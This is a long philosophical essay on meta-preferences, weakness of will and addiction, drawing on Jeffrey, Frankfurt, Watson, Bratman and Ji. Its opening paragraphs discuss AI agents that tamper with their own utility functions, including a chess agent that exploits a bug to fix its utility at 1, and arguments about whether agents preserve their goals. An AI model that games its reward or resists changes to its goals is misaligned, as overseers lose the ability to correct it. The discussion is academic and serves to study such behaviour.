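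A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything the highest score. For example, an agent whose task is to win at chess finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1, after which it has no reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function but doesn't foresee that changing the function would affect its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to changing it, and might seriously damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present function, but it foresees the effect of a change. It sees that it would win fewer games with its utility fixed at 1, so it leaves the function alone.

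Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, meaning that whatever it becomes will still act as well as possible by its original utility function. Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result by assuming that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues did not need that assumption, so their agent may break ties in any way.

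If the agent keeps its utility function, its later self will do whatever is best by that function, and a self with different aims can at most do equally well. In the strength condition, this means G can never exceed S. M is zero because Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent's utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which utility function it has. The left-hand side therefore can't exceed S, so no change that matters is worth making.

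The smoker differs from this agent because she cares which preferences she has, so her M is above zero. She also can't rely on her later self to do what she now thinks best, because by ten in the evening she may value smoking at 10 instead of 4. Even if M were zero, she might want to lose the craving so that she would act tomorrow the way she wants to today. The realistic agent doesn't have this problem, because its utility function stays the same unless the agent changes it.

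Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the argument that a rational agent has to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Before it abandons the goal, it has not yet gone wrong, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, an online defence of their argument, accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and denies only that giving it up is irrational. If this is right, the smoker does not violate means-end rationality when she ignores S in changing. The argument seems weaker if she has to swallow a pill than if she just stops caring, because she still wants to smoke as she swallows it and can see what it will do. The argument is also only about what reason requires, so even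 if it is right, S may still stop her from taking the pill.

### Giving up a preference in order to satisfy it

Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent's surroundings don't respond to changes in its utility function. MacIntosh studied cases in which they do. In one, you have no marbles and want as many as possible of somebody else's. He is tired of guarding them and will give you five, but only if you come to want exactly five. If you keep wanting as many as possible, you get none, so by the standard of that preference you should give it up.

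MacIntosh considers a person's preferences rational if no other set would do more to bring about what they rank highly. If another set would, the person should adopt it. In the marbles case, S is negative because you satisfy your wish for marbles better by losing it, so the condition can hold even if M and G are both zero.

MacIntosh gave a more serious example in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992). A nuclear power wants to minimise harm to everyone, but its enemy will attack unless the country would really want to retaliate. He supposed that wanting to retaliate has a 99 per cent chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is about 98. Being free not to retaliate is worth only 50. The country's wish to minimise harm therefore gives it a reason to acquire a wish to retaliate if attacked.

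These gains would make little sense if satisfying a preference always required still having it. MacIntosh pointed out that some preferences can be satisfied after they are gone. People buy life insurance, for example, because they want their families to be secure after they die, when they will no longer want anything. But a craving is more like the wish for a moonlit swim than the wish to provide for one's children, and giving a former smoker the cigarettes she used to want would not console her.

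MacIntosh also thought that a rational person's preferences could change directly, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. If so, c would be zero. He allowed that a person who can't do this might bring about the change by taking a pill, undergoing conditioning or hypnotherapy, or choosing different company. An addict has to use such methods, which account for most of c.

### What would she pay to want something else?

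The strength condition also determines how much the smoker would give up to be rid of the craving. In the cool state, M + G − S is 3, so she would give up anything worth less than 3. During a craving the sum is −3, so she would take even a free pill that removes the craving only if she were also given something worth more than 3.

*Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, by the economist Hayashi (2024), builds a general model of such payments. It starts with a puzzle about a woman who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she doesn't like it now, future evenings at difficult concerts look like a waste by her present taste, but if she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire. Hayashi proposes that she cares about her later self's welfare, roughly as a parent cares about a child's, and judges that this later self would be happier with the taste.

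In his model, a person in each period ranks combinations of three things: what she consumes now, the life she will lead from the next period on, and the preference she will have when she leads it. Her utility now takes the form

U(now) = W(x, φ(U(next))),

where x is her present consumption and U(next) is her later life as her later self would judge it. The function φ rescales that judgement according to how her present self regards the new preference, and W combines the result with x. The amount of x she would give up to have one future preference and not another is what she would pay for it.

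This changes how S enters the decision. If the smoker's later self does not want cigarettes, she loses nothing by not having them, and the present smoker counts the loss only to the extent that φ leads her to disapprove of the new taste. She will therefore often give up more than the strength condition allows. But Hayashi also assumed that the later self acts on the preference the present self chose for her, so his model does not cover relapse. He mentioned a related model, developed with Norio Takeoka, that is closer to the addict's position because the person in it thinks she should change her tastes but is tempted to keep them.

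Hayashi's other example is a woman who wants to become more patient. Becoming patient takes effort now and brings benefits later, but an impatient person gives little weight to later benefits. Hayashi had earlier found that people who start with enough wealth and patience invest in becoming more patient, which leads them to save more and invest in patience again. People who start below a certain level see both their patience and their savings decline. A wish for more patience can therefore fail because acting on it requires the patience the person lacks.

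Between judging only by present preferences and adopting a later self's point of view, there is room for compromise. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues proposed that people choose a worldview by giving a weight of λ to their present outlook and 1 − λ to the one they would adopt. The smaller λ is, the more flexible the person's mindset. Their theory is about the worldviews that shape how people judge their experiences, but the idea extends to the smoker. If her later self would feel no loss at giving up cigarettes, she counts only λ times S, and the condition becomes M + G > λS + c. During a craving, when S is 10, she would take the pill if λ were below one half. (This also answers MacIntosh's objection about films and houses, because weighted preferences produce one ranking and not two opposed ones.)

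### Three ways to fail every time

Suppose a smoker has wanted for forty years to be rid of her craving and still has it. The strength condition allows three explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

The craving may always have been too strong. Perhaps S never falls below 8, even on her calmest mornings. In that case, with M + G at 7, she would refuse even a free pill. Her meta-preference is real, and she would be pleased to wake up without the craving if something else could replace what she gets from smoking. But she values what she would lose more than what she would gain, so her meta-preference will keep failing until M or G rises or S falls.

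Alternatively, her meta-preference may be strong enough, but only when she cannot act on it. At breakfast S is 4 and she would take the pill, but the clinic opens in the evening, when S is 10. Or the treatment may take six weeks of daily doses, so she has to choose it again during every craving. A remedy taken at breakfast that wears off by night would not help her either. If someone offered her a lasting change that she could make in one calm hour, her forty years of failure might end that morning.

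In the remaining case, the condition holds and a lasting remedy is available, but she doesn't take it. She calmly judges the pill better by 7 to 6 and has it in the house, yet day after day she leaves it untouched. She may be too tired or too low to act on what she values, as Stocker thought people could be, or something other than her valuation may control what she does. The psychology of craving offers several candidates for the latter. A larger M would not necessarily help her, because she already values the pill more and fails to act on that valuation. Anyone who defines a preference's strength by what people choose has to deny that this case is possible and say that she never preferred the pill.

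All three women smoke for forty years and say they wish they didn't want to. We could tell them apart by offering each of them, at a calm moment, a free pill that would cure her permanently. The woman whose meta-preference was strong enough only at times when she couldn't act on it would take the pill. The other two would decline, and we would have to ask them why. One thinks that, on balance, she is better off smoking. The other thinks she should take the pill, and might be grateful to a friend who put it in her hand.

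## Can a consistent person prefer not to have her own preferences?

The strength condition compares a smoker's craving with her wish to lose it on a single scale. That comparison makes sense only if a consistent person can have both, and philosophers disagree about whether she can.

### Jeffrey's smoker

In "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974), Richard Jeffrey describes a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. The economist Jun Hyun Ji credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of such a case in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025).

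Jeffrey wrote preferences with a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences to make a longer one. With S for "I smoke" and N for "I abstain", the smoker's two preferences are

S Pref N

(N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N).

Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that "Pref" belongs to the same grammatical category as C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication, which means roughly "necessarily, if A then B". With either symbol, knowing whether A and B are true is generally not enough to tell whether the sentence joining them is true. "S Pref N" is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref", which let Jeffrey write preferences of any order.

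The two lines don't contradict each other because the first compares smoking with abstaining, while the second compares two preferences she could have. Similarly, someone can believe that her flight is dangerous and wish she didn't believe it. The smoker would contradict herself if she also accepted "N Pref S", which reverses the first line.

We still need to show that one set of values can produce both preferences. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a sentence is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the sentence is true. Suppose the smoker imagines 100 evenings like tonight and values them as follows.

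| What she prefers | What she does | Number of evenings | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smokes | 76 | 3 |
| Smoking | Abstains | 19 | 1 |
| Abstaining | Abstains | 4 | 5 |
| Abstaining | Smokes | 1 | 0 |

The evenings when she smokes have an average value of about 3.0, and those when she abstains about 1.7, so she prefers smoking. But the evenings when she prefers abstaining average 4, and those when she prefers smoking average 2.6, so she would rather prefer abstaining. The two preferences differ because she is usually fighting a craving when she abstains, but when she prefers abstaining, she usually abstains without having to fight one.

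This works only because she sometimes fails to do what she prefers. If she were certain to act on her preference, the rows in which she goes against it would disappear. She would abstain or smoke only when she preferred to, so every evening of abstaining would be worth 5 and every evening of smoking would be worth 3. She would rank abstaining above smoking, so she could not be Jeffrey's smoker.

Many decision theorists would blame Jeffrey's theory for this result, because it lets her count abstaining as good news about her cravings, even though abstaining tonight would not make the craving go away. If she takes the craving as given and considers only what each act would cause, smoking is worth 3 and abstaining is worth 1, so she prefers smoking, however reliably she acts on her preferences. She can still wish that she preferred abstaining, because that would give her an evening worth 5.

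### Must she prefer the preferences she has?

Alejandro Pérez Carballo rejected Jeffrey's proposal in "Rationality & Second-Order Preferences", a 2018 article in the journal *Noûs*. In the abstract, he granted that it seems natural to think of an unwilling addict as having preferences she does not endorse, but he argued that we can't model this by saying that she prefers not to have them. He claimed that plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. He ended with two other ways to think about the addict. The abstract doesn't state the assumptions or describe the two alternatives.

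A simple argument for a similar conclusion, which may not be his, applies the reasoning about Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent to people. If a preference matters to the smoker only because of the choices it leads her to make, different preferences could only lead her to choices she now considers worse, or at best equally good, so she has no reason to want them.

This seems right for many ordinary preferences. Ji retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Sören Halldén about a patient who prefers orange juice to grape juice, either juice to water, and water to gasoline. Brain surgery will leave him unable to tell one pair apart, either water and gasoline or orange juice and grape juice, and the surgeon asks which preference he wants to keep. He keeps his preference for water over gasoline, because a mistake there would be much worse. Halldén concluded that the value of preferring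 one thing to another is the difference in value between them. By that rule, every strict preference the patient has is worth something to him. But as Ji points out, the rule covers only preferences the patient already has and doesn't address whether it might be good to act against them, so it leaves out the unwilling addict.

The simple argument does raise a problem for some smokers. Suppose a smoker says she prefers smoking, all things considered, including the harm to her lungs. She then says she would rather not have this preference, because of that harm. Either she is counting the harm twice or she did not fully count it the first time. If she has weighed everything that smoking does to her, she needs another reason to object to the preference.

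She may also object to a preference she does not have yet. At breakfast she prefers abstaining, and hopes that at ten that night she won't prefer smoking. She can be happy with the preferences she has at breakfast, so she is not a counterexample to Pérez Carballo's conclusion. Some unwilling addicts may be like this, but Frankfurt's is not, because he wants to be moved by a different desire even while he takes the drug.

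### Preferences that matter apart from choices

The simple argument assumes that the smoker cares about a preference only because of the choices it produces, but people often care about their preferences for other reasons.

A craving can hurt even when it doesn't change what someone does. A smoker on a ten-hour flight cannot smoke, but her craving still makes her miserable, and she would rather not have it. She may object only to the ache, not to the preference. We could test this by offering her a pill that removes the ache but leaves her preferring smoking to abstaining. If the pill would satisfy her, she has no meta-preference against her preference for smoking. But such a pill may be impossible, because part of what hurts may be wanting a cigarette and not getting one. If her ache is like Parfit's example of agony in this way, she can't object to it without objecting to the desire.

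Shame is a clearer case. If the last copy of the film that is a man's guilty pleasure has been destroyed, his taste for it will never affect another choice, but he may still be ashamed of it because he thinks a better person wouldn't have it. This doesn't seem inconsistent, since minimal standards of rationality usually require a person's preferences to fit together, for example by not being circular, and leave her free to care about whatever she likes. We could rescue the simple argument by adding that nobody cares about their preferences for their own sake, but this would just assume that there are no unwilling addicts of the kind Jeffrey had in mind.

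Other people may also reward or punish a preference, as the owner of the marbles does in MacIntosh's example. An insurer, for instance, might charge more to people who prefer smoking, but it has to infer that preference from their purchases. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) models a consumer who knows that people draw such inferences. When she chooses one item from a set, an observer infers that she prefers it to everything else in the set. She therefore ranks pairs, each made up of an item and what choosing it would reveal about her.

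Such a consumer might buy chewing gum while the insurer is watching, even though she prefers cigarettes. Being watched gives her a reason to hide her preference, but not yet to lose it. If the insurer could reliably detect the preference with a brain scan and charged her for having it, hiding it would no longer work. She could then consistently want to lose it, even if she expected never to smoke again.

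So if Pérez Carballo's conclusion is meant to cover these cases too, his assumptions must either rule out some of these ways of caring about a preference or imply that they are not ways of caring about the preference itself. The smoker on the plane is the easiest case for him, since she may be content to lose just the ache, and the man ashamed of his taste in films is the hardest, because he wants to lose the taste itself.

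### Ji's model of what a choice reveals

In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, Ji (2026) takes a different approach, in which people value a choice both for its outcome and for the preference it reveals. The paper opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, and she replies that he should want to.

She might be upset because the dishes are dirty, because he chose not to wash them, or because he dislikes washing them even when he does it. The 2025 draft separates these complaints and models the one about his choice. Ji uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one had it, which is narrower than a meta-preference in the usual sense. In one of Ji's examples, a killer has decided not to kill but still wishes he didn't want to kill. He already behaves as he would like to, so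 he has nothing left to wish for in Ji's sense.

The model has an observer, Amy, who judges the choices of Bob, although they may be the same person. She ranks acts of choosing, each of which consists of an option x and the menu A from which Bob chose it. If she cares only about what his choices reveal, she gives each act the score

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v represents Amy's ideal, the ranking she thinks Bob should have, and r(A) is the option against which she judges choices from that menu. If Bob has only one option, his score is 0, because he gave nothing up. The ideal need not be moral. Ji mentions the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Bruce, who agrees to take part in a crime and then loses his nerve. Bruce may see this as a failure of self-control, even though his conscience is against the crime.

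Ji derives the formula from a set of axioms. Most of them adapt standard requirements, for example that Amy can rank any two acts and that her rankings don't run in a circle. The distinctive axiom, Relativity, requires that for any two menus, Bob could make a choice from each that Amy ranks equally. (Menus here include lotteries between the options on them.) If every choice from one menu were better than every choice from another, Amy would be judging what Bob gets and not what he prefers. For example, an investor who wants a partner who cares about money should favour someone who chose $10 over nothing to someone who chose $20 over $30.

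The standard r(A) can be strict or lenient. Suppose parents value homework at 10 and television at 0, and their child chooses homework 55 per cent of the time, for an average of 5.5. Parents who compare this average with the best option give the child a score of −4.5, while parents who compare it with the worst give a score of 5.5. Ji calls the first attitude purely paternalistic and the second purely libertarian.

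Neither attitude always fits how people feel about their choices. Someone who chooses clean water over polluted water has little to be proud of, while an alcoholic who chooses coffee over wine may be very proud. Ji therefore lets the standard depend on u, the ranking that Amy expects Bob to follow. Its value is

v(r(A)) = max(v + u) − max u,

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. (The formula is borrowed from Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation.)

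### Why remove the best outcome?

Ji applies this to a man who divides money between himself and a stranger. He expects to be selfish, so u is the amount he keeps, but he thinks he should be generous, so v is the amount the stranger gets. He can choose a fair division of $5 each or a selfish one that gives him $6 and the stranger $4. We can add a third option that gives each of them $7.

With only the fair and selfish options, the highest total of v and u is 10 and the highest u is 6, so the standard is 4. Adding the third option raises these figures to 14 and 7, so the standard rises to 7. Each of his scores is the amount the stranger gets minus the standard.

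| Option | Score without the $7 option | Score with the $7 option |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| $6 for him, $4 for the stranger | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 7 = −3 |
| $7 each | Not available | 7 − 7 = 0 |

The best outcome is $7 each, but he can score 1 only if that option is unavailable. On the shorter menu, he gives up a dollar to be fair and can be proud of it. On the longer one, the option that pays him the most also pays the stranger the most, so he sacrifices nothing. If he cared only about his act of choosing, he would remove the $7 option, even though this costs both of them money. Ji notes that this result goes against common conjectures in earlier work.

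Ji also extends the model to people who care about outcomes, by adding the value of the outcome to the score. Suppose each dollar the chooser keeps is worth 0.25 to him. The fair choice from the shorter menu is then worth 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, while $7 each from the longer menu is worth 1.75, so he still removes the $7 option. If that option gave them $9 each, he would be indifferent, which means he would give up as much as $4 for the pride of choosing fairly. But if each dollar were worth 1 to him, he would keep even the $7 option, because it would be worth 7 and the best choice without it only 6.

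A smoker could have a similar reason to avoid a good substitute for cigarettes. She is proud of refusing a cigarette at a party because she expects to want it. Suppose the host offers a substitute that is as good for her as abstaining and more enjoyable than smoking. She deserves no special credit for taking it. If she values the pride of refusing enough, she would rather go to a party without the substitute. This would be a strange choice if she wanted to quit for her health, but it makes sense if she wants to be someone who refuses.

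In the extended model, a smoker can also be consistent when her preference over outcomes puts smoking first and her ideal puts abstaining first, because she can still have a single complete ranking of her acts of choosing. She smokes if the outcome matters more to her and abstains if the ideal does. She can consistently prefer, in Ji's sense, to behave as if she had another preference. This doesn't refute Pérez Carballo, since a smoker who abstains for the sake of her ideal may still prefer smoking and may or may not want to lose that preference.

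It would be hard to find out whether anyone has preferences like these. Ji proposes offering people the two menus in private and seeing whether they give up the $7 option. But someone who would have been proud of choosing fairly from the short menu may feel guilty about picking that menu himself, since doing so costs the stranger $2. He might therefore keep the $7 option even though he would have been happier if somebody else had removed it. To get around this, Ji suggests giving people menus they did not choose and asking how much pride or guilt they associate with each option.

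In another proposal, the stranger sees how each candidate behaved in an earlier game, then chooses who will divide the money. If the divider will have to choose between the fair and selfish divisions, a stranger who wants money should pick someone who has chosen the fair one over the selfish one, and avoid anyone who has done the reverse. Someone who took $7 each has not shown which of the other two divisions he prefers, and neither has someone who had only one option. The stranger would then be ranking other people's preferences, but only to get more money.

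Jeffrey's smoker is harder to detect. If she can only smoke or abstain, Ji's model implies that her behaviour will look the same as that of someone with an ordinary ranking of the two, so her smoking doesn't show that she would rather have preferred abstaining. We may learn more if she can also choose between parties and picks the one where nobody will offer her a cigarette.

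## Does a meta-preference carry authority beyond its strength?

A smoker can, without contradiction, prefer smoking and wish she didn't, and her wish may lose to the craving every time. Many people would still give the wish an authority that the craving lacks. When Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug, they would say that he wanted to refrain and the craving overpowered him, not that he wanted the drug and overcame his scruples. If they are right, the authority of his meta-preference can't come from its strength, because the craving is stronger.

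The claim that a meta-preference carries authority beyond its strength can mean two things. It may mean that an addict's wish to refrain is more truly his own than his craving is, or that the wish gives him more reason to refrain than its strength alone would suggest. One can be true without the other, because a person may have excellent reason to ignore a desire that is thoroughly his own.

### Watson's objection

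Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that Frankfurt had not explained why some desires are more a person's own than others. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Suppose the addict's craving has a strength of 10 and his desire to refrain has a strength of 6. If his second-order volition adds 3 to the desire to refrain, the craving is still stronger, 10 to 9. If it adds 5, he refrains, but only because that side is now stronger, 11 to 10. It makes no difference in either case that the volition is about another desire.

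Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, having several and not caring which prevails. One could answer that a volition is hers if she endorses it with a third-order desire. But she could also be a wanton about her third-order desires, and the same question comes up at every level. If every desire needs a higher one to make it hers, no desire is ever hers. If some desire can be hers without a higher one, Frankfurt has to explain why it can't be a first-order desire.

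Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question about them remains. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to go any higher. If it means more, he argued, then her commitment gives the desire its standing, and the levels of desire contribute nothing. He added that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. For example, a smoker can commit herself to not smoking without first forming a view about her desire to smoke.

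### Frankfurt's later replies

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being of a higher order. As Rostbøll recounts, he defended decisive commitment by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the total, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop and accept it without reservation once she believes that further accurate checks would only confirm it. Likewise, a smoker may ask herself whether she wants the craving not to move her, and stop asking when she is sure that more thought would give the same answer. Frankfurt said that a person who decides in this way makes a desire fully her own and, to that extent, constitutes herself.

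The comparison with arithmetic explains why she may stop reflecting, but it may not explain why her answer has authority. A sum has a correct total whatever the person adding it believes, and her confidence is justified only if she added correctly. Frankfurt didn't say what would make a commitment correct in the same way. If nothing does, a smoker who is sure of her wish to quit and one who is equally sure of her wish to keep smoking have both constituted themselves, and neither can be mistaken.

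Decisions also raise their own difficulty, which Rostbøll credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. People can make decisions without noticing or without being satisfied with them. A smoker might decide at midnight to stop trying to quit, and in the morning see that decision as another thing that went wrong.

Frankfurt replied in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) by replacing decision with satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire endorsing it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied, in his sense, means having no interest in making changes. It doesn't require a further judgement that no change is needed, so it ends the regress without adding another level. He called a person "wholehearted" if her higher-order desires do not conflict. The opposite is ambivalence, in which a person has no settled position to identify with.

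Rostbøll objects that this makes the satisfied person look much like a wanton, who also has no interest in changing what moves him. One smoker might have no interest in questioning her wish to quit because she has thought about it and found nothing wrong with it. Another might be satisfied with her endorsement of smoking because forty years of failing to quit have worn her out. Rostbøll concludes that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied, and in particular whether she is satisfied only because she could not have done otherwise.

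The philosopher Greenspan draws on her own years as a smoker to describe another way to become satisfied too easily. Several of her attempts to quit failed because she felt she needed to smoke to make progress on a paper. She could have ended the conflict by deciding that she was a smoker by temperament, but she thinks this might have been self-delusion that blocked out the harm of smoking. She suggests that a smoker may do better to keep seeing the impulse as something external that she can shed. If so, it is sometimes better to stay divided than to become wholehearted.

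### Watson on valuing and desiring

Watson's own explanation relies on where a desire comes from. He distinguished valuing something, or judging it to be good or worth pursuing, from merely desiring it. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. In another, a losing squash player wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something they see no value in, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

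A lasting desire can be like this too. Watson compared a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with one who decides that a celibate life would suit him best. The second man gives up something he values for something he values more, while the first sees no value in what he gives up. So if the strength condition counts only what each man values, S is above zero for the second man and zero for the first, however strong the first man's desires are.

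Watson allowed that any desire can give a person a reason to act, because it may torment her until she does something about it. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. Watson also mentioned tranquillisers and cold showers. On this view, a smoker who finds no value in cigarettes has as much reason to cure the craving as to give in to it, and more if the cure lasts.

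Watson distinguished a person's valuational system, the considerations that determine what she judges best, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. When the two disagree, her own will may prevent her from getting what she most values. The unwilling addict's wish to refrain can therefore represent him even when it loses, because it comes from what he values, while the craving would persist whatever he valued.

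This makes his meta-preference a by-product, since the reasons to refrain are also reasons to want his desire to refrain to prevail. Watson thought the judgement about what to do generally comes first and produces the second-order volition. He answered the regress by arguing that a person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others she still accepts, so she can't step back from all of them at once. Stanovich made much the same point with Neurath's boat. The point implies that some of her values must represent her, but it doesn't establish which ones.

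Watson admitted that valuing is hard to define. Valuing something partly involves wanting it, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. He suggested that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. But he recognised that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. A smoker who sincerely says at ten in the evening that life is too short to give up cigarettes may be expressing her values, or a judgement that will pass with her craving.

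Upbringing causes a similar problem. Watson describes a person who feels an aversion to divorce, and may even call it wicked, although he sees no good reason to stay married. He acquired the aversion from his culture and doesn't value what it protects. Larry's disgust at his attraction to men might be another example. But if Larry still defends the principle behind his disgust in a cool moment, that principle is one of his values by Watson's test, even though he acquired it in the same way.

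A footnote concedes that the distinction can't separate weakness of will from compulsion, because Austin's dinner guest and the helpless addict both act against what they value.

### Bratman on plans and policies

Bratman looked for authority in the role that plans play in a person's life. Unlike a wish to travel, a plan to fly on Tuesday settles the question, so the traveller can book a hotel, cancel a meeting and stop weighing alternatives. Bratman argued that people also adopt policies about their own desires, such as never treating a craving as a reason to smoke. In his view, such a policy can represent where a person stands because it connects what she does now with what she did last year and means to do next year. Like Frankfurt, he required that she be satisfied with the policy, which he took to mean that it doesn't conflict with her other policies about her desires.

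Bratman's account explains why a passing wish to be rid of a craving has less authority than a resolution someone has arranged her life around. It fits the unwilling addict less well. If he relapses every time, his policy against taking the drug has little effect on what he does when the drug is in front of him. It may still lead him to make appointments at a clinic and apologise to his family. But if it had no effect on anything, Bratman's reason for giving it authority would no longer apply, and its authority would depend on a kind of strength after all.

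The account also doesn't require a policy to be sensible. Someone may have a settled policy of ignoring his grief and arrange thirty years around it, with bad results. His life would be unified, but we might doubt that the policy represents him better than the grief does.

These accounts can disagree about a single person. *Addiction and autonomy* lists three things that philosophers have taken an addict to "truly want": what her second-order volition favours, what she judges best all things considered, or what suits the long-standing preferences and values that unify her agency. For the smoker with an examination at noon, these three may conflict. Her second-order volition may favour abstaining, while her judgement favours smoking beforehand and her policy for ten years has been to smoke only after dinner. If she then smokes at breakfast, she acts on her judgement and against the other two,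 and it isn't obvious whether she has failed to do what she truly wants.

### Kara's savings

Even if philosophers agreed on which desires are most a person's own, they could still disagree about how she should weigh them when deciding what to do. In a 1992 article, Alfred Mele considered a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override any lower-order ones that conflict with them. On this theory, the smoker ought to abstain whenever she would rather prefer abstaining to smoking, no matter how much she wants a cigarette.

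The view that a meta-preference overrides a lower-order preference seems less attractive when the lower-order preference is the prudent one. Kara prefers saving her money to spending it, but she would prefer to prefer spending. Perhaps she envies her carefree friends. If her meta-preference overrode her preference for saving, she ought to spend, even though she thinks saving is better and has no doubts about her pension.

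One could object that Kara's meta-preference is only a passing wish, and that a fully considered one would override the preference it opposes. But then its authority seems to come from her having considered the matter. The judgement that a preference is bad seems to carry weight, and a person can have a second-order preference against something without making that judgement. Mele himself denied that higher-order desires amount to decisive judgements about what is best, which makes it harder to see why they should override anything.

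A milder proposal is that a meta-preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours. (The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a related but stronger view, that a preference gives someone a reason only if she endorses it on reflection.) To see what the extra weight would do, suppose Kara puts the following values on four ways her evening could go.

| What Kara prefers | What she does | Value to her |
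|---|---|---|
| Spending | Spends | 9 |
| Saving | Saves | 6 |
| Saving | Spends | 4 |
| Spending | Saves | 2 |

She would most like to be someone who prefers spending and spends. But tonight she prefers saving, and going shopping won't change that. Saving is worth 6 to her and spending is worth 4, so she should save. If we added 3 to the case for spending because of her meta-preference, we would be treating spending money as the same as wanting to spend it. She would then spend and have an evening worth 4 instead of 6, and she would be no closer to the evening she wanted.

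The table also suggests a better role for her meta-preference. If a month with her carefree friends would give her a taste for spending, it would raise the value of an evening from 6 to 9, and she should join them if that improvement is worth more than what she would give up. Critics of both proposals therefore hold that higher-order preferences matter only when we judge actions that change or maintain a person's preferences. In those cases, the meta-preference belongs in a single ordering with everything else she wants, and like any other preference it may outweigh the others or be outweighed. The strength condition treats M in the same way.

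The unwilling addict's wish to be without the craving gives him a reason to enter a clinic but, as with the smoker's single cigarette, usually no extra reason to refuse the dose in his hand. His second-order volition does apply to the dose. The single ordering can include this too, by ranking an evening of craving and refraining above one of craving and giving in. But the volition's weight in that ordering depends on how much he cares about it, and being second-order adds nothing to that weight.

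Someone who thinks meta-preferences have special authority could object that this leaves out what is wrong with the addict's situation. The addict not only has an unsatisfied preference but also disowns the craving that moves him. If disowning the craving means judging the drug worthless, Watson's account already covers it. If it only means having a further desire that opposes the craving, then the meta-preference is just one more competing desire.

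### Huckleberry Finn and the Porsche

Reflective endorsement sometimes favours the worse course. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and comes to believe he is robbing Jim's owner. He resolves to report Jim and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two armed men ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them. He lies to protect Jim and concludes that he is too weak to do right.

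The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise. Spending time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, even though he can't put it into words or reconcile it with the morality he learned. His reluctance responds to a real moral reason that his considered judgement misses. If Huck also wishes he were hard-hearted enough to do what he thinks is his duty, he has a meta-preference against his sympathy, and it is good that this meta-preference fails.

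Huck is a difficult case for each account of authority. He would defend the principle that stolen property should go back to its owner, so on Watson's test it appears to be one of his values. Being wholehearted about it, or making it a lifelong policy, would have made him worse. Watson could reply that Huck's principle is only an acquired aversion, like the fear of divorce. But Huck states it with conviction, and it is hard to deny that he values it without relying on our own view that slavery is wrong.

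The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagines wanting things like Porsches and also wanting to be rid of that desire. On reflection, he might decide to remove the second desire instead, because it is spoiling his fun. His considered judgement would then go against his second-order desire, so we couldn't defend that desire's authority by saying that it represents reason against appetite.

Neither example shows that people should trust their urges over their considered judgements. Huck could not have followed the advice to act on his urge when it was wiser than his judgement, because he thought the urge was more foolish. A person's considered judgement may be the best guide she has. This gives it some authority, as good evidence has, but someone who knows better may still be right to hope that she ignores it.

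### Do people place the true self with the endorsed desire?

In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) proposes that the familiar reaction to the unwilling addict has nothing to do with whether she endorses her craving. In his first case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving is not part of her true self. In the second, she is repelled by heroin but wishes she could lose her aversion and join her friends, who all use it. Most of us don't conclude that the aversion is foreign to her true self, although she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. Knobe's explanation is that people assume the true self draws a person towards what is good, so they don't see a desire for heroin as part of it.

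The main experiments behind this idea come from a 2014 article by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three experiments with 803 Americans. The originals had 130 and 201 participants. In one experiment, each participant read twelve short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed. Four changes were morally good, four were bad and four were neutral, such as preferring a different kind of computer. Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self (described in the question as the deepest and most essential part of them), from a surface self learned from society or others, or from neither.

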